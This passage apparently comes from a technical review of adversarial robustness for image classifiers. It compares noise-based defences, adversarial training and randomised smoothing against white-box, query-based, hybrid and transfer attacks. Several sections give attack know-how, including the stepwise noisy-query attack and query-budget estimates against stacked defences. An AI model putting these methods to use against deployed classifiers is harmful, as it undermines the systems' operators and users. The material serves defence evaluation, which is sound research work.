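As the theorem states, robustness as they define it falls as the classifier adapts to the noise. But the classifier without noise gets the most answers right under attack. The noise appears to help only because it first removes many fragile correct answers from the comparison.

The theorem applies only indirectly to small input noise. The fall from 85.7% to 83.9% depends on noise with a mean of 1, which shifts all the inputs in the same direction. The noise used by Byun and colleagues has a mean of zero, so the network has no shift to learn. The further fall to 82.2% comes from the majority vote, whereas an input-noise defence returns a single answer. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the noise distribution and can optimise directly against the average decision boundary.

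Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks under white-box attack. They added Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.5 to images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and took a vote over 500 predictions. A targeted attack almost never worked on the original network at σ = 0.3 or more. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images restored clean accuracy but made the attack much more effective.

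Gao and colleagues concede that random defences hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries, because the noise disturbs the search. Gao writes in the slides for the paper that these defences "still make black-box attacks harder". Their warning therefore concerns white-box robustness and attackers who can reproduce the defence on their own machines.

#### Noise on a network that tolerates noise

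A better test for query-based attackers uses networks that have already learned to tolerate noise, such as the fine-tuned networks in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Without noise at inference, the paper's seven score-based attacks failed against these networks 23% of the time on average on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. With noise at σ = 0.05, they failed 66% and 51% of the time. Noise therefore still hindered these attacks even though the networks had learned to tolerate it.

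This test can't show whether fine-tuning made the noise somewhat less effective, because the paper's main comparison has no ordinary network with noise at the same σ.

#### When steepness cancels

The paper's Theorem 3, which limits the probability of a wrong sign to 2Lσ√d / |h|, helps to explain the result. The paper approximates the true change |h| as Lμ‖u‖ for a step μu. Substituting this gives

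2σ√d / (μ‖u‖),

and the steepness limit L has disappeared, so a smoother network doesn't by itself make the noise less effective.

The approximation assumes that the margin is nearly linear over the step and that the step points in the steepest direction. Most steps don't. If the margin is linear but the step can point anywhere, the exact probability of a wrong sign is

Φ(−s·|cos φ| / (√2 σ)),

where s is the ℓ2 length of the step, φ is the angle between the step and the margin's gradient, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The steepness still cancels, but the angle does not.

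Adversarial training would make the noise less effective if it brought the gradient closer to the directions that attackers try. This is likely for directions from a robust surrogate, because the gradients of robust networks resemble one another, but there is no reason to expect it for random directions. Whether the two defences are independent therefore depends on the attacker. They worked well together in the published tests with random search or ordinary surrogates, but neither kind of attacker can exploit the similarity between robust networks' gradients.

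#### Training with the randomness switched on

The order in which the developer adds the layers also matters. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied networks that apply several random transformations to each image and average the results. Accuracy on ImageNette was 70.8% under a standard attack that averages gradients over the randomness, and 6.3% under the paper's stronger attack.

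They then trained the network on adversarial images while the transformations were active. On CIFAR-10, this still did worse than adversarial training without randomness. They attribute this to the attack used in training, which was too weak against a random network and so produced weak examples to learn from.

The usual stacked defence avoids this problem because the developer finishes adversarial training before adding any noise. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a series of published defences and concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't use it in a principled way.

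### An attacker who prepares for both layers

An attacker who expects a stacked defence would use a robust surrogate to choose directions and average the target's outputs to reduce the noise. There appears to be no published test of this attack on a stacked defence. The table uses the formula for the probability of a wrong sign to estimate how many pairs of queries the attacker would have to average to get the sign right 90% of the time, assuming steps with an ℓ2 length of 0.1.

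| Cosine between step and gradient | Wrong sign, one pair, σ = 0.01 | Pairs needed, σ = 0.01 | Pairs needed, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (random direction) | 49% | 3,650 | 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 14 | 329 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 1 | 21 |

The cosines of 0.05 and 0.2 are assumptions rather than measurements for robust surrogates. At a cosine of 0.2, the attacker needs only 42 queries per step even with noise at σ = 0.05, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers 238 steps. At a cosine of 0.05, the same budget covers 15 steps. Whether the attack works could therefore depend almost entirely on how well the surrogate matches the target.

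A query limit might protect the target even if the surrogate matches well, but some defenders can't impose one. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware. The attacker can't read its parameters but can query it without limit.

Tests of hybrid attacks with ordinary surrogates are a poor guide to how well this attacker would do. *RobustBlack* tested TREMBA, which uses a surrogate to learn a compact set of perturbations and then searches that set by querying the target. At 4/255, TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 but only 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. The second rate was low because the surrogates shared too few weaknesses with the robust target.

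#### Attacks with batches of noisy queries

The closest published attack adds noise of its own. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a region of images that fools the target with at least a chosen probability. The attacker sees only labels and proceeds as follows:

1. Alter the image so that an ordinary pretrained ResNet-34 extracts very different features from it, averaging over random noise.
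2. Send the target a batch of noisy copies of the altered image, typically 50, and count the wrong labels. The count gives a lower bound on the probability of fooling the target.
3. Move the altered image back towards the original for as long as the bound stays above the chosen threshold.
4. Draw new noisy copies from the resulting region and submit them.

Because the attacker measures a probability from the start, the defender's noise does little to disrupt the search. With input noise at σ = 0.02 and no adversarial training, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet, while the other attacks in the comparison averaged 30% and 25%, respectively. Across the tests, the defender's noise slightly helped the attacker, reducing the number of queries by 2.1% and the size of the perturbation by 4.2%, because it added to the attacker's own noise.

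These perturbations are large. On ImageNet, the version with the surrogate needed an average of only 154 queries, but the images were an ℓ2 distance of 14 from the originals, nearly three times the limit that Byun and colleagues set. The default threshold was also only 10%, so the attacker might have to submit about ten copies to get one mistake.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair evaluation should estimate a random defence's average prediction over many draws, rather than count the defence as beaten when a single answer is wrong by chance. This is the right standard for a defender who returns that average. But users of an input-noise defence receive a single answer, so an answer that is wrong by chance is still a mistake for them.

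Hong and colleagues tested adversarial training separately from noise defences. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, the version of the noisy-query method with the surrogate reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 21.2%. Square attack reduced it to 5.7% with changes of about the same ℓ2 length. The noisy-query method is therefore strong against noise but not unusually strong against adversarial training, and these separate results don't show how well it would work against both together.

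#### Averaging on the attacker's own machine

An attacker who copies the defence can average out its randomness without querying the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this against purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the classifier sees the image. The attacker builds the adversarial image on one diffusion-based purifier, averaging the loss over that purifier's random draws, and then submits the image to systems with other purifiers.

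At 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. One of them was DiffPure, which had stopped almost all of RaPA's targeted attacks. Heavy randomness at the target is therefore not a reliable defence against transfer attacks if the attacker can craft adversarial images using a similar defence.

The surrogate and the target used the same classifier behind their purifiers, which gave the attacker an advantage. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the purifiers' shared weaknesses. They treat adversarial training as a separate family of defences, so the result is only indirect evidence about a defence that combines purification with adversarial training and hides its classifier.

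### Which attacks researchers have tested

The table lists the closest known test of each type of attack on a network with both defences. Some tests used a different kind of randomness. Unless noted, success rates exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | Closest test with both layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based, with averaging | *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, input noise at σ = 0.05 | 15% mean success on CIFAR-10, 23% on ImageNet |
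| Decision-based | Byun and colleagues, learned noise in the network's layers | 18.7% mean success on CIFAR-10, including earlier mistakes |
| Hybrid, ordinary surrogates | Byun and colleagues, input noise at σ = 0.01 | 22% success on ImageNet |
| Transfer-based | Kurakin and colleagues, resizing and padding averaged over 30 patterns | 92.4% accuracy |
| Transfer-based, small Gaussian noise | No known test | – |
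| Transferred image, submitted repeatedly | No known test | – |
| Hybrid, robust surrogate and averaging | No known test | – |
| Universal perturbation | No known test | – |
| ℓ2 attack on a network trained for ℓ∞ | *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, SimBA | 5% success on ImageNet |

The last result is encouraging but weak evidence, because noise easily disrupts SimBA. On ImageNet, the attack already failed 61% of the time against an ordinary network with noise at σ = 0.02. A stronger ℓ2 attack would be a better test.

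The most surprising omission is a test of purely transfer-based attacks on a network with small Gaussian noise, since it would be easy to run. A researcher would only need to make adversarial images on a surrogate model and submit them to an adversarially trained network with the noise on and off. Lucas and colleagues recommend such a comparison for any randomised defence, because a deterministic version is often just as robust. Submitting each image ten times would also show whether repeated attempts help the attacker, and using robust surrogates would make both tests harder for the defence.

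### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change smaller than a certain ℓ2 length can alter the answer. Because the guarantee concerns the final image, it holds whether the attacker found that image with queries, a surrogate or full access to the model's parameters, so there is no need to list attacks.

#### How the guarantee works

The defender classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, give the certified radius as

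R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, this becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The guarantee holds because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. Moving the image by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it, which lowers p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The class keeps its majority as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Larger noise makes the clouds overlap more, so the guarantee extends further.

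#### Why one noisy answer certifies nothing

The defender has to estimate p_A from the votes. If all n copies agree, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. The table gives the resulting radius, which is the largest possible for n copies because any disagreement would reduce it.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Radius at σ = 0.01 | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
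| 1 | 0.1% | none | none |
| 10 | 50.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.025 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.032 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.038 | 0.95 |

A single prediction gives no guarantee because it could be the minority class. Establishing which class has the majority takes ten unanimous predictions. Even with 100,000 noisy copies, noise at σ = 0.01 certifies a radius of only 0.038, less than a hundredth of the ℓ2 budget of 5.0 that Byun and colleagues allow.

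#### What the guarantee costs

Each copy needs its own pass through the network, so certifying an answer with 100,000 copies takes 100,000 times the computation of a normal prediction. A service can use far fewer copies if it returns the vote without certifying it.

The noise also lowers clean accuracy, by about 26 points for the certified method in Dong and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark.

The guarantee covers every type of attack, but its radii are much smaller than the budgets in most attack experiments, including the tests of stacked defences. Covering the full ℓ2 budget of 5.0 with 100,000 unanimous copies would take σ = 1.3, more than the range of a pixel value. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, an ℓ2 radius of 0.95 on an ImageNet-sized image guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.0025 per pixel value, about 0.6 of a step on the 255-step scale.

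Li and colleagues try to extend smoothing to several norms without access to the target model's parameters. The defender trains a copy of the target on the target's answers, applies smoothing to the copy, and shapes the noise to enlarge the certified radius. They report that certified accuracy, the share of images that the defence classifies correctly with a guarantee at a given radius, is more than 20% higher than with earlier black-box defences. They call the method universal because it covers different norms and target models, but it too protects an image only within its certified radius.

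#### Combining smoothing with adversarial training

Adversarial training can enlarge the radius by making the network more consistent under noise. In a method Salman and colleagues proposed in 2019, the developer looks for the change to each training image that most reduces the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. In the usual stacked defence, the developer instead trains against changes to a single image and adds small noise afterwards.

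At σ = 0.25, raising p_A for an image from 80% to 95% would nearly double its certified radius, from 0.21 to 0.41. Training takes more compute, because every attack step requires a gradient for each noisy copy.

Within the certified radius, no change to the input can alter the majority class, so it doesn't matter that a majority vote gives a query-based attacker steadier answers. Beyond that radius, the defender depends on how robust the network happens to be.
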